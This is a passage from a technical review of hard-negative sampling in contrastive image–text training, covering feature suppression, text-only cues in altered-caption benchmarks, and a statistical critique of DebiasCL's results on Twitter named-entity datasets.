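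The subtraction corrects for this at any $\beta$ in theory, but in practice it relies on very few positives, usually one altered copy of the anchor. With one positive, the weighting cancels out of the subtracted term, so the correction stays the same size as $\beta$ rises, while the influence of false negatives grows. In the example with four negatives, suppose the one with a score of 5 is false. It contributes 5 to the sum at $\beta = 0$, 10 at $\beta = 1$ and 13.9 at $\beta = 2$, but the method subtracts 2 each time.

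An experiment by Robinson, Chuang and colleagues supports this explanation. With ordinary positives, raising $\beta$ did not always improve accuracy. When they used class labels to choose positives from the anchor's class, accuracy rose with $\beta$ until it levelled off. Better information about what matches the anchor made very hard negatives safe to use. Gradually lowering $\beta$ during training also made the results less sensitive to its initial value.

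Training with hard negatives breaks down when nothing limits how hard they can be. In *Hard Negative Sampling via Regularized Optimal Transport for Contrastive Representation Learning*, Jiang, Ishwar and Aeron (2022) prove that when a model trains against the worst possible negatives without knowledge of the classes, an encoder that gives every input the same vector is an optimal solution. The worst negative can be a copy of the anchor, which no encoder can place further away than the positive, so a useful encoder can't achieve a lower worst-case loss than a constant one.

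To avoid this, Jiang and colleagues penalise negative distributions that differ too much from random sampling. With one common penalty, the solution has nearly the same exponential form as the tilted distribution, and a weaker penalty corresponds to a higher $\beta$. This justifies the formula theoretically and explains why $\beta$ has to stay moderate.

False negatives can also encourage shortcuts. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) analyses the case where several reports in a batch fit the same X-ray. If four reports fit equally well, an encoder that represents the medical findings perfectly assigns each a probability of 25%, so its loss is log 4 = 1.39. The standard loss can fall further only if the encoder uses something that links the X-ray to its own report and not to the other three.

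When four reports agree on the findings, a model can only pick out the one paired with the X-ray by using some other cue. This might be a mark left by one hospital's scanner, together with that hospital's usual phrasing. If the model gives each of the four reports equal probability, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 for every unit by which such a cue raises the paired report's score (before exponentiation). The rate would be zero if the target were an equal share for all four reports. Accuracy in classifying X-rays can therefore decline while the training loss keeps falling. Hard-negative weighting could strengthen this effect, since the other three reports would be among the hardest negatives.

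### Why one feature improves at another's expense

Even if every negative is a true negative, training on hard ones can discourage a model from encoding the features they share with the anchor. Suppose that one batch contains only squares, the next only circles, and so on. Shape can't help the model find the positive, because every candidate in a batch has the same shape. Robinson, Sun and colleagues prove that if the anchor, the positive and all the negatives always share a feature, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses that feature.

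The proof follows from the second term of the loss. The best encoder spreads the squares evenly over the whole sphere, because this makes them easiest to separate from one another, and it does the same with the circles. The two distributions are then identical, which is the definition of suppression. Keeping squares and circles in separate regions would leave less room for the differences that matter within each batch.

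Hard negatives come close to this condition. If an encoder relies on colour, the hard negatives for a red square are mostly other red images. Concentrating training on them makes the encoder use shape and texture, but it also makes colour less useful.

The results on Trifeature fit this account. Encoders trained with a high temperature and a low $\beta$, which make the task easy, represented colour well but shape and texture poorly. With a low temperature and a high $\beta$, they represented shape and texture better and colour worse. On STL-digits, harder negatives made encoders better at recognising objects and worse at recognising digits.

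Losing a feature can help. If the digits are a shortcut and the task depends on the objects, learning the objects instead of the digits is an improvement. But hard-negative sampling doesn't take the task into account. It makes whichever features the encoder currently relies on less useful, so it can also suppress features the task requires.

Tonmoy (2026), in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, found a similar trade-off in a model that matches audio with text. Training it further on large amounts of speech raised its accuracy from 13.3% to 89.4% on spoken keywords but lowered it from 34.8% to 21.1% on emotions. The model could match a spoken word with its caption without representing the tone of voice.

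Tonmoy fine-tuned the model on 29,428 clips whose captions named an emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter, but its accuracy on emotions barely changed. The captions also mentioned things such as ducks or a train, which were enough to identify the clip. A smaller set of 7,442 recordings, in which actors speak the same twelve sentences in six emotions, raised accuracy on emotions to 50.8% and lowered accuracy on keywords to 84.5%.

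The next two experiments bear more directly on how to choose negatives. Tonmoy put clips with similar scenes into the same batch, but accuracy on emotions was 22.2%, compared with 23.1% for random batches. The captions still differed in small details that were enough to tell the clips apart. When Tonmoy replaced the 25,392 different captions with 16 descriptions of tone of voice, accuracy on emotions rose from 22.1% to 31.0%, and accuracy on keywords fell from 93.0% to 90.3%.

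The new captions are also simpler labels, which may account for part of the gain. On recordings of improvised speech, the improvement was only from 20.4% to 22.3%. Still, the similar batches failed, and other methods that group samples by one property could fail for the same reason. Making negatives more alike in that property doesn't force the encoder to use the intended evidence if other differences remain.

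### Training on an easy and a hard version together

Robinson, Sun and colleagues propose implicit feature modification to avoid the trade-off. During training, it alters the images' vectors rather than the images themselves, moving the positive's vector away from the anchor and the negatives' vectors towards it. This weakens the differences the encoder currently uses to tell the positive from the negatives. The encoder trains on both the original and the altered vectors, so the old features remain useful while new ones develop.

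The best small movement turns out to have a simple formula. It lowers the similarity of the positive by $\varepsilon$ and raises that of every negative by $\varepsilon$:

$$L_\varepsilon = -\log\frac{e^{(c(x,x^+)-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(c(x,x^+)-\varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{(c(x,x_i^-)+\varepsilon)/\tau}}.$$

The final loss is the average of $L_\varepsilon$ and the standard loss. For the photograph of two dogs, the correct caption has a similarity of 0.6 and the negatives have 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lowers the correct caption's similarity to 0.5 and raises the negatives' to 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1, so the frisbee caption now ranks above the correct one. At a temperature of 0.5, the standard loss is 0.87 and $L_\varepsilon$ is 1.12, so the final loss is 1.00.

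On Trifeature, the method improved recognition of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. On STL-digits, it improved object recognition only slightly, without harming digit recognition. On ImageNet-100, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1% with the best of three values for $\varepsilon$. For lung scans, the vectors explained 61.5% of the variation in one measure of breathing capacity, up from 56.6%, though some gains on other measures were not statistically significant. Training on the altered vectors alone was no better on average than standard training, so the benefit comes from combining the two.

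It's less clear that the method works by removing particular features. If $P$ is the positive's score and $S$ is the sum of the negatives' scores, the altered loss simplifies to

$$L_\varepsilon = \log\left(1 + e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}\,\frac{S}{P}\right).$$

Like the debiased loss with one positive, it therefore changes only the strength of training for a single anchor, not the direction.

The strength changes most for pairs that the encoder already matches well. If the positive has 99% of the total, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 raises the factor that scales the pull on it from 0.01 to 0.015 at a temperature of 0.5, and to 0.36 at a temperature of 0.05. The encoder therefore keeps training on pairs it can already match using an easy feature, which may give it time to learn other features.

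In the tests with planted numbers, the method helped only a model that already had other features. Bleeker and colleagues found that it raised CLIP's score from 57.9 to 73.8 on Flickr30k and from 13.9 to 23.4 on MS-COCO, a larger gain than latent target decoding achieved. VSE++, which was trained from scratch, still scored about zero. If an encoder has learned only the number, making the number harder to use may not be enough to make it learn other features.

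Robinson, Sun and colleagues also say that the method isn't suited to removing pixel-level shortcuts and doesn't directly show which features it has weakened. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) approaches the trade-off differently, by training the model in stages so that it learns new features at each stage while preserving the earlier ones.

### What the theorem implies for object density

The result on shared features suggests that density-guided mining could help, because the encoder should come to rely on other features if density is less useful for telling the mined posts apart. This is an inference from the theorem, not an experimental finding, and DebiasCL only partly meets the theorem's conditions.

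The theorem requires the pictures to have the same density, but the mined pictures are merely the densest in their batch. On average, the top four of 16 span about 18 percentile points, compared with about 88 for the whole batch, so mining removes most of the variation in rank. The actual densities may still differ widely, because a few very crowded pictures or very small files can lie far above the rest. If density followed an exponential distribution, in which low values are common and high ones rare, the top four would span 55% of the batch's range on average.

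DebiasCL also forms groups of crowded pictures but not of sparse ones. In the theorem, batches of squares alternate with batches of circles, so shape is useless in every batch. DebiasCL's random-sample loss still compares crowded pictures with sparse ones. Density is useful in those comparisons, so training still favors keeping it. A design closer to the theorem would sort the batch by density, split it into four groups of four and compute a contrastive loss within each group.

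The features in the theorem are independent, but object density is related to what a picture shows. Crowded pictures often show concerts, matches or groups of friends. If all four mined pictures contain people, the presence of people is also a shared feature, and representing it does less to reduce the training loss. This could hurt the recognition of names, because a visible person is often useful evidence.

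Training departs most from the theorem in the number of negatives, which the theorem assumes is infinite. Standard CLIP training uses very large batches, such as 32,768 pairs, and *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (2026) reports that smaller batches lead to weaker representations. Suppose that both the picture and the text reveal a feature with ten equally common values, such as the kind of event. In a mined set of four, this feature alone separates the anchor from all three negatives with probability 0.9³ ≈ 73%. With the 15 negatives of the full batch, the probability falls to 21%, and with a batch of CLIP's size it is practically zero.

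A model can therefore easily solve a small set with one simple feature, even if that feature is no longer density. The theorem's pressure to spread vectors evenly over the sphere is also weak when the model has to keep only four pairs apart. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* reports that batch size hardly affected the trade-off between digits and objects, but its main experiments used batches of 1,024, so they offer little guidance on sets of four.

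The argument also relies on the assumption that density helped with matching. Density is a property of the image, and the control by Bleeker and colleagues suggests that a cue in only one modality has little effect. An encoder could use density only if the texts contained some trace of it, such as several names or words like "team" and "festival". Without such a trace, the contrastive loss doesn't reward the encoder for representing density, and the mining has no shortcut to remove.

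A linear probe could test this inference by predicting object density from the image vectors of two models, one trained with hard-sample mining and one without. If the inference is correct, the probe should be less accurate on the model trained with mining. Probing for the presence of people in the same way would show whether mining had also weakened evidence the model needs to recognise names.

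## Can hard negative captions create new shortcuts?

Researchers who train image–text models can write hard negatives instead of searching a dataset for them. They change a word or relation in a true caption so that it no longer fits the picture. "Two dogs in the snow" might become "Two cats in the snow". Only the animal differs, so the model should have to identify the animals in the picture. But if the change makes the caption sound odd, the model can use a different shortcut and reject the caption from its wording alone.

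### Changing one word in a true caption

Hard negative captions address a real weakness. *HyFL-CLIP* (2026) tested whether models score a long, true caption higher than a copy with one word replaced. Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for longer texts, scored the true caption higher 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

NegCLIP, an influential method from 2023, fine-tunes CLIP on captions whose words have changed places. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) gives its loss for matching image $i$ with texts, which in the notation used so far is

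$$L_i = -\log\frac{e^{c(v_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{c(v_i,t_j)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{c(v_i,\tilde t_j)/\tau}}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the image, $t_j$ are the true captions in the batch and $\tilde t_j$ are their altered copies. The half of the loss that matches texts with images stays the same.

In this loss, an altered caption is never the right answer, so the model can lower its loss by recognising wording typical of altered captions. Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog on a purple sofa. A simple rule replaces "brown" with another colour from the same scene and produces "a purple dog". This swap is meant to catch a model that only checks whether purple occurs in the picture, since such a model will accept the caption. But a reader who has never seen the photograph would guess that the caption is false.

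An invented example shows how much this can lower the loss. The true caption has a similarity of 0.6 to the picture, and the purple-dog caption has a similarity of 0.55. With only these two candidates and a temperature of 0.1, the loss is 0.47. If the text encoder learns to place implausible captions further from all images, so that the second similarity drops to 0.25, the loss falls to 0.03 even though the model still hasn't checked the dog's colour.

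### Checking the captions without the pictures

Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues (2023), in *HNC*, measured how recognisable such captions are. They started from scene graphs, which list the objects in a photograph with their attributes and relations, and filled in templates such as "The {object} is {attribute}". They then trained BERT on the captions alone to tell true ones from altered ones. With equal numbers of both, 50% accuracy would mean that BERT had found no cue. As they tightened the rules for choosing the replacement, its accuracy fell:

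| Rule for the replacement | Accuracy of BERT without images |
|---|---|
| Any suitable value from the same scene | about 70% |
| Only plausible combinations, all equally likely | about 66% |
| Plausible combinations, as frequent as in true captions | about 58% |
| Only combinations that occur in the scene graphs | about 57% |

The first rule produced captions such as "the man is eating a couch". The second removed most of the nonsense, but BERT's score fell by only about four points because the altered captions still used words in different proportions. "To the left of" and "to the right of" are by far the most common relations in the scene graphs, so choosing every relation with equal frequency made these two too rare in the altered captions. If "to the left of" appeared in 40% of true captions and 5% of altered ones, a caption containing it would be true 89% of the time, even though no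 single caption would look wrong.

BERT's accuracy gives only a lower bound on the problem. If $p(t)$ and $q(t)$ are the frequencies of text $t$ among true and altered captions, the best possible text-only accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_t |p(t) - q(t)|.$$

A stronger language model might come closer to this value than BERT did.

The check also misses altered captions that are still true. In one of the paper's examples, "a sleeping cat" became "a beautiful cat", which is a false negative if the cat is both. Dönmez and colleagues filtered out altered captions whose spatial relations still fit the picture, but BERT's accuracy was almost the same with and without this filter (57.6% and 57.4%).

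To test whether the cues affected image–text models, Dönmez and colleagues trained several models from 2022 or earlier on the captions made under the strictest rule. They then tested the models on captions written by people, with and without the pictures. VisualBERT's overall accuracy was 67.9% with pictures and 53.6% without, so wording explains little of its overall result. But on counting captions such as "There are two jars", it scored 66.0% with pictures and 64.0% without, and ViLBERT scored 73.0% and 65.0%. Dönmez and colleagues attribute the high counting scores without pictures to typical quantities. A living room usually has one sofa, for example, so a caption with another number is probably false. LXMERT, trained on the same captions, scored 71.5% on counting with pictures and only 46.5% without, so models don't always rely on a cue that is in their training data.

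The human-written test uses the same twelve caption types as the training data. On VALSE, a benchmark that other researchers built, VisualBERT's average rose from 48.4% to 54.4%, a much smaller gain than on the human-written test. Its accuracy rose by 9.2 points on small numbers but by only 1.3 points on questions where the false caption contains the more common number. A model that had partly learned typical quantities would show this pattern.

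### Benchmarks that text-only models can solve

Tests of image–text models can have the same problem. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined benchmarks in which a model chooses between a true caption and an altered one. Many altered captions were nonsense ("The grass is eating the horse") or ungrammatical. Two text-only programs, one that scores plausibility and one that checks grammar, beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten tasks.

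Hsieh and colleagues then built a new benchmark, also called SugarCrepe. They used ChatGPT to write fluent, altered versions of MS-COCO captions, and people removed those that still fitted the picture. Finally, they selected a subset in which neither text-only program could identify the true caption.

They used both kinds of test on models that they had fine-tuned with different alterations. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

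| Alterations used in fine-tuning | Rule-made test: replaced words | Rule-made test: swapped words | Rule-made test: added negation | SugarCrepe: replaced words | SugarCrepe: swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 68.8 | 61.2 | 84.8 | 70.8 |
| Replaced words | 94.5 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 74.9 |
| Swapped words | 82.9 | 94.5 | 77.6 | 85.5 | 76.2 |
| Added negation | 77.2 | 68.9 | 99.5 | 85.0 | 70.3 |

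Training on replaced words closed 96% of the gap to human accuracy on the rule-generated version of that test, but only 25% on SugarCrepe. The clearest case is the last row, where negation training gave nearly perfect results on negated captions and almost no improvement on anything else. In the negation tests, only the false captions contained an added "no" or "not", so a model could succeed by rejecting any caption with either word.

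SugarCrepe also has text cues. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained a captioning model, fine-tuned it on MS-COCO and tested it on SugarCrepe without the images. It chose the true caption in 82.4% of cases, compared with 72.9% for CLIP with the images. Some cues are very simple, such as caption length. When the alteration adds an object, the false caption is longer, and a language model usually gives longer sentences a lower total probability. LLaMA was right in 92.0% of those cases.

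The selection step removed only the patterns that its two programs could detect. The grammar checker used in that step scored 52.7% on average, but two other models from the same family scored about 68%, and a larger text-only model scored 79.5%. Some of the small gains in the SugarCrepe columns above may therefore also come from wording.

### Models that reject harmless rewordings

Even if a benchmark contains text cues, image–text models may not use them. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) tested the models more directly, using caption changes that preserve meaning. "A cat and a dog" means the same as "a dog and a cat", so both captions should score higher than a false one.

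Fine-tuning on hard negatives nearly always made models more sensitive to such harmless changes. The models most sensitive to harmless word swaps were those trained to reject swapped words, and the same held for word replacements. On some tests, as much as 39 points of the apparent accuracy came from cases where the model scored the original caption above the false one but did not score the harmless rewording above the false one.

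This failure differs somewhat from the purple dog, because "a cat and a dog" contains nothing odd for a text-only model to detect. Every swap during training had made a caption false, so the models had no examples to help them learn which swaps change a caption's meaning.

Later work found similar limits with negation. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests models with queries for pictures without a certain object, in uncommon combinations. NegCLIP and a model fine-tuned on synthetic negation data returned pictures containing the excluded object more often than the original CLIP did. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) questions whether hand-made negatives are a promising direction and instead trains models on the concepts in captions.

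### Choosing concrete words to alter

In *Concrete Jungle*, Im, Madhwal and Gupta (2026) keep the method but propose replacing words for things people can perceive, because replacing "dog" visibly changes a picture, while replacing a word for its mood may change almost nothing. They looked up words from MS-COCO captions in a database of concreteness ratings and favored those with high ratings. A language model, Qwen3-32B, then replaced the chosen word, and an image generator made a picture to fit the new caption.

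They also found that altered pairs had little influence in large batches. With 1,024 original pairs, the hard negative received less than 20% of the push on all negatives. Their loss therefore adds a margin $m$ to its score before exponentiation, which depends on the concreteness rating $r$ of the altered word:

$$m = \frac{4}{1 + e^{(4-r)/0.15}} - 2.$$

A rating of 4.8 gives a margin of 1.98, which multiplies the negative's weight by about seven. A rating of 3.8 gives a margin of −1.17, which cuts the weight to about a third.

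The table compares CLIP, two earlier methods that train on altered captions (NegCLIP and CE-CLIP) and three versions of the new method. SugarCrepe++ adds a second correct caption in different words, which must also score higher than the false one. Winoground contains 400 sets of two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and its group score counts the sets in which a model makes every match correctly. The last column shows the percentage of Flickr30k pictures for which the model ranks a correct caption first.

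| Training | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++, image to text | Winoground, group | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.4 | 59.4 | 7.50 | 37.0 |
| NegCLIP | 82.5 | 62.8 | 8.00 | 42.2 |
| CE-CLIP | 85.3 | 47.7 | 5.00 | 22.7 |
| Random words | 78.3 | 63.4 | 8.00 | 48.0 |
| Concrete words | 81.7 | 65.1 | 8.75 | 45.1 |
| Concrete words and margin | 83.0 | 66.2 | 7.75 | 42.1 |

CE-CLIP beats CLIP by almost 10 points on SugarCrepe but trails it by almost 12 on SugarCrepe++, a pattern we would expect if it rejects unfamiliar wording. The new method improves on both, so it seems to avoid this problem. Choosing concrete words contributes more to the gain than the margin does. A constant margin of 1 averaged 54.07 over the compositional tests, and the variable margin averaged 54.18. Ordinary retrieval on Flickr30k got worse as scores on altered captions rose, but it stayed better than CLIP's.

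Some of these tests are closer to the training data than others. SugarCrepe and SugarCrepe++ use captions altered by a different language model, but they too start from MS-COCO captions and mostly replace, swap or add words. Winoground is the most independent test, since people wrote both captions. On it, the full method got only one more set right than CLIP out of 400, and every score in the Winoground column is below the 16.7% expected from random guessing.

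The generated pictures may explain part of this difference. Because each altered caption is the correct answer for its own generated picture, the model can't treat every odd caption as wrong. But it could learn to match machine-altered captions with machine-made pictures. Udandarao and colleagues found that generated pictures are easy to tell from photographs, and the numbers that Bleeker and colleagues planted caused harm when they appeared in both picture and caption. A model that learned this shortcut would do well on SugarCrepe, where the picture is a photograph and only the false caption is machine-made, but would gain nothing on Winoground. Winoground is also harder in other ways, so this is only a possible explanation.

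### Negatives made from vectors

Changing vectors instead of words avoids odd sentences. *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* computes new negative vectors from the captions in a batch that lie closest to an image. It tests six methods, including blending two vectors, moving one farther from another and adding random noise.

Using the recipes naively made the model worse. A model given ordinary CLIP training on a small web dataset reached 10.4% accuracy on zero-shot ImageNet classification, which requires matching pictures with class names without further training. Accuracy fell to 7.6% with all six recipes when some of them combined image and text vectors.

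One cause is similar to the purple dog example. Image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the common space. Moving a caption's vector away from the image's vector puts it outside the region where real captions lie, so the model can reject the caption by its position. In this recipe, 87.8% of the synthetic negatives were easier than the easiest tenth of the real hard negatives.

Replacing the image's vector with that of its correct caption keeps the synthetic vector closer to real text but introduces false negatives. For example, a synthetic vector that is 40% the correct caption and 60% an unrelated one at right angles to it has a cosine similarity of 0.55 to the correct caption. Accuracy with these recipes was 8.7%.

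The paper's final method, SNAP, keeps only two recipes: mixing two wrong captions and adding noise to one. The resulting vectors are about as similar to the correct caption as random captions are. They raised accuracy to 10.0%, but it stayed below ordinary CLIP's because the learned temperature quickly hit its lower limit. With the temperature fixed at the same value for both, SNAP reached 11.0% and CLIP 10.1%. Giving real hard negatives more weight was enough to reach 10.5%, so the synthetic vectors added about half a point.

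SNAP also improved most results on datasets not used for training. For one model trained on a larger web collection, it raised the share of Flickr30k pictures with a correct caption in first place from 53.6% to 55.1%. But the main experiments measure ordinary retrieval and classification, and don't test whether the model can reject an altered caption or still works when a familiar correlation no longer holds.

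### Margins for near-identical captions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Which Negatives Matter?*, work with dense captions and create no negatives. Dense captions describe a picture in a paragraph and often closely resemble one another. In their experiments, a strong model separated most captions so quickly that the standard loss was below 0.001 on 80% of batches within the first pass through the data, but the model still confused the most similar captions.

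HN-CLIP adds $\gamma g_{ij}$ to the similarity score of each negative, where $g_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between its caption and the correct one. At the default $\gamma = 0.5$, a caption with a similarity of 0.93 to the correct caption gets a bonus of 0.465, and the correct caption has to score higher by that much before the loss becomes small. An average pair of captions in the DOCCI dataset already has a similarity of 0.84 before fine-tuning, which gives a bonus of 0.42, so much of the margin is common to all negatives. At CLIP's usual temperature of about 0.01, however, the difference of 0.045 between these two bonuses still multiplies the relative weight of the closer caption by about 90.

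The next table shows how often the model ranks the right picture first for a caption. Training and test data come from the same collection for DOCCI and Long-DCI, but for Urban-1K the model trained on paragraphs from a different collection.

| Strength of the margin (γ) | DOCCI | Long-DCI | Urban-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.5 | 71.0 | 92.0 |
| 0.25 | 87.8 | 76.4 | 91.7 |
| 0.5 | 88.3 | 78.9 | 90.2 |
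| 1.0 | 88.0 | 80.1 | 88.2 |

On familiar data, the margin helps at every strength. On Urban-1K, results get worse as the margin grows, probably because the model learns distinctions that matter mainly among the training captions. Liu and colleagues also report that a model trained on the DCI dataset beat methods trained on DOCCI itself when tested on DOCCI. That result shows that the whole method transfers well, but the Urban-1K figures isolate the effect of the margin.

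### The pattern a selection rule leaves

Whether a rule for choosing negatives creates a shortcut depends on where its traces appear. If the rule affects only the negatives, as in NegCLIP, its traces show which captions are wrong, and the model can lower its loss by detecting them. Making the negatives more natural weakens this cue but may not remove it, judging by the 57% in the BERT check and the history of SugarCrepe.

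Density-guided mining selects whole image–text pairs from real posts. Each mined text is the correct match for its own picture, so the model can't reject a text merely because the rule selected it. But the rule does change what the model trains on. If crowded pictures mostly come with posts about concerts and sports matches, the extra loss mostly rewards distinguishing between such posts, just as concrete words give a model more training on visible objects than on abstract qualities.

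A link can be stronger in the mined set than in the full data. For example, 50% of all posts might name a person, compared with 80% of the posts with the densest pictures. Comparing the words, name types and image sizes of mined posts with those of other posts would reveal such differences before training starts.

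## What do the density-mining experiments show?

Xin Zhang and colleagues tested DebiasCL on two collections of tweets with pictures. It scored slightly higher than the earlier systems they compared it with, but not all the gains from mining appear where their explanation predicts. A well-trained text-only model also scores almost as high.

### The two Twitter datasets

Most MNER research uses the same two datasets, Twitter-2015 and Twitter-2017. The figures below come from *Hierarchical Aligned Multimodal Learning for NER on Tweet Posts* (2023), which introduced a later system, HamLearning.

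| | Twitter-2015 | Twitter-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Training tweets | 4,000 | 3,373 |
| Validation tweets | 1,000 | 723 |
| Test tweets | 3,257 | 723 |
| Names in the test tweets | 5,078 | 1,351 |
| Persons | 36% | 46% |
| Locations | 33% | 13% |
| Organisations | 17% | 29% |
| Miscellaneous | 14% | 12% |

Some papers, including *I2SRM* (2023), also use the name "Twitter-2017" for a larger collection with 1,459 test tweets. The version in the table is a filtered copy of that collection, so scores on the two aren't comparable. The labels also contain errors. *I2SRM* uses a copy of Twitter-2015 with some of these corrected by other researchers, and *Prompting ChatGPT in MNER* (2023) describes the labelling of Twitter-2017 as more complete and standardised. A system may therefore lose points for correct answers on Twitter-2015.

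Xin Zhang and colleagues found that the number of objects in the picture differed from the number of names in the text in 85.58% of the pairs in Twitter-2015 and 84.04% of those in Twitter-2017. In about 65% of pairs, there were more objects than names.

Mismatches are common, but these percentages don't measure whether they do harm. Tweets in the two datasets contain 1.6 and 1.8 names on average, while an ordinary photograph may contain a dozen detectable objects. If a tweet names one person and the picture shows that person at a desk with a laptop and a cup, the pair counts as a mismatch even though the picture is helpful.

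The percentages also depend on the detector. According to the HamLearning paper, Mask R-CNN trained on MS-COCO, which has relatively few object classes, finds fewer objects than a detector trained on a dataset with more classes. Switching to Mask R-CNN from the detector with more classes lowered HamLearning's F1 by only 0.16 points on Twitter-2015 and 0.40 on Twitter-2017. The exact number of detected objects therefore seems to matter little, at least for that system.

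### The main result

DebiasCL reached an F1 of 75.28 on Twitter-2015 and 86.84 on Twitter-2017. UMGF, the best earlier system in the comparison, reached 74.85 and 85.51. The text-only baseline, BERT-CRF, reached 71.81 and 83.44. BERT-CRF is BERT with a conditional random field, a layer that scores the tag sequence as a whole and so avoids impossible sequences.

DebiasCL beats UMGF by 0.43 F1 points on Twitter-2015 and 1.33 points on Twitter-2017. If a system gives about as many answers as there are true names, one point of F1 corresponds to 1% of the names, so DebiasCL got about 22 more names right out of 5,078 on Twitter-2015 and about 18 more out of 1,351 on Twitter-2017.

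Xin Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs of DebiasCL, so how much its score varies with the random seed is unknown. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *ITA*, trained a comparable system that converts pictures into text. Over five runs with images, it averaged 75.60 on Twitter-2015 and 85.72 on Twitter-2017, and its best runs reached 76.01 and 86.45. The best run beat the average by 0.41 points on Twitter-2015, almost exactly DebiasCL's lead over UMGF, and by 0.73 on Twitter-2017, about half of the lead there.

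Wang and colleagues note that most earlier papers report the best score rather than the average. Other systems vary less. The main system in *Prompting ChatGPT in MNER* had standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.09 over three runs, and a version with BERT had 0.19 and 0.10.

Some papers in this field also use the test data to choose their settings. *Multi-Granularity Cross-Modality Representation Learning for Named Entity Recognition on Social Media* (2022) states that its learning rate, number of objects and other settings gave the best performance on the test set in a small search. Wang and colleagues report that another system, RpBERT, used the test set to select its best model. Both practices make scores higher than they would be on new tweets.

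For DebiasCL, the number of mined posts, $N$, is a setting of this kind, and one of the scores reported for it is inconsistent. For $N = 3$, the paper reports an F1 of 74.78 on Twitter-2015, but the precision and recall beside it give an F1 of about 73.8. A single wrong digit would explain the difference. If the lower value is right, mining three posts gives an F1 about 1.5 points below the main result. That drop is more than three times DebiasCL's lead over UMGF, so the lead would depend on choosing $N$ well.

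### Gains by number of objects

To test their explanation, Xin Zhang and colleagues divided the tweets into three groups by comparing the number of detected objects with the number of names. The table shows how much density-guided mining changed F1 in each group.

| Objects compared with names | Twitter-2015 | Twitter-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer objects | −0.02 | −0.48 |
| Equal numbers | +0.37 | +2.09 |
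| More objects | +0.82 | +1.19 |

If mining helps the model cope with surplus objects, the gain should be largest in the bottom row. This holds on Twitter-2015, but on Twitter-2017 the largest gain is on tweets with equal numbers, which have no count mismatch to correct.

Mining seldom selects pictures with only one or two objects. Most posts with equal numbers of names and objects have such pictures, because most tweets have only one or two names. Mining can select exceptions, like the concert photograph of four friends, but a gain on the others would have to come indirectly, from better representations in general.

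The gain of 2.09 points could also be chance, because the group with equal numbers has only about 119 test tweets. At the average of 1.87 names per tweet, these contain about 222 names, so the gain amounts to four or five names. Suppose that for 10% of the names, only one of the two versions, with or without mining, is right, and that each is equally likely to be the right one. The difference between their scores would then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{22} \approx 4.7$ names, or 2.1 points, so a gain of this size would not be unusual even if mining had no effect.

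The groups with more objects provide better evidence because they are larger. On Twitter-2015, this group has about 2,100 test tweets with about 3,300 names, if its share of the test set is also 65% and its tweets have an average number of names. The gain of 0.82 points is then about 27 names, with a standard deviation of 18 under the same assumption about disagreements. The gain on Twitter-2017 is about 10 names out of 880, with a standard deviation of 9. Both gains are in the predicted direction, but under this assumption either could be due to chance.

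The results by group also give an estimate of how much mining contributes overall. Let $T_g$ be the number of correct answers in group $g$, $A_g$ the number of answers and $G_g$ the number of true names. The overall F1 is then an exact weighted average of the group scores:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\sum_g T_g}{\sum_g (A_g + G_g)} = \sum_g w_g F_{1,g}, \qquad w_g = \frac{A_g + G_g}{\sum_h (A_h + G_h)}.$$

An overall score must therefore lie between the lowest and highest group scores. If mining doesn't change the group weights much, the overall gain is also close to the weighted average of the group gains. Weighting the groups by their share of tweets gives an overall gain of about 0.6 points on Twitter-2015 and 1.0 on Twitter-2017. Tweets with fewer objects than names have more names than average, so their group should have more weight than its share of tweets. The overall gains are therefore probably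 a little smaller, perhaps 0.5 and 0.8.

By this estimate, DebiasCL without mining would score about 74.7 on Twitter-2015, slightly below UMGF, and about 85.9 on Twitter-2017, slightly above it. Most of DebiasCL's lead over UMGF thus depends on the mining. The rest of the system, including its first contrastive loss, improves little on UMGF.

It's also unclear whether mining helps because of density. The hard-sample loss has twice the weight of the random-sample loss, so adding it triples the total weight on matching pictures with texts. A gain could come from this extra training, regardless of which posts the system selects. Applying the same loss to four or five posts chosen at random would separate the two explanations.

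### A stronger text-only baseline

DebiasCL's lead over text-only BERT-CRF, 3.47 points on Twitter-2015 and 3.40 on Twitter-2017, is weaker evidence that the pictures help than it looks, because this baseline was poorly trained. Wang and colleagues trained their own BERT-CRF and got averages of 74.79 and 85.18 over five runs. *Prompting ChatGPT in MNER* lists a BERT-CRF from another study with almost the same scores, 74.71 and 84.96. DebiasCL's lead over Wang and colleagues' baseline is only 0.49 and 1.66 points.

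| System | Picture used at test time | Twitter-2015 | Twitter-2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-CRF, as cited for DebiasCL | no | 71.81 | 83.44 |
| BERT-CRF, trained by Wang and colleagues | no | 74.79 | 85.18 |
| UMGF, as published | yes | 74.85 | 85.51 |
| UMGF, rerun by Wang and colleagues | yes | 74.42 | 85.27 |
| DebiasCL | yes | 75.28 | 86.84 |
| ITA, average of five runs | no | 75.67 | 85.98 |
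| ITA, average of five runs | yes | 75.60 | 85.72 |

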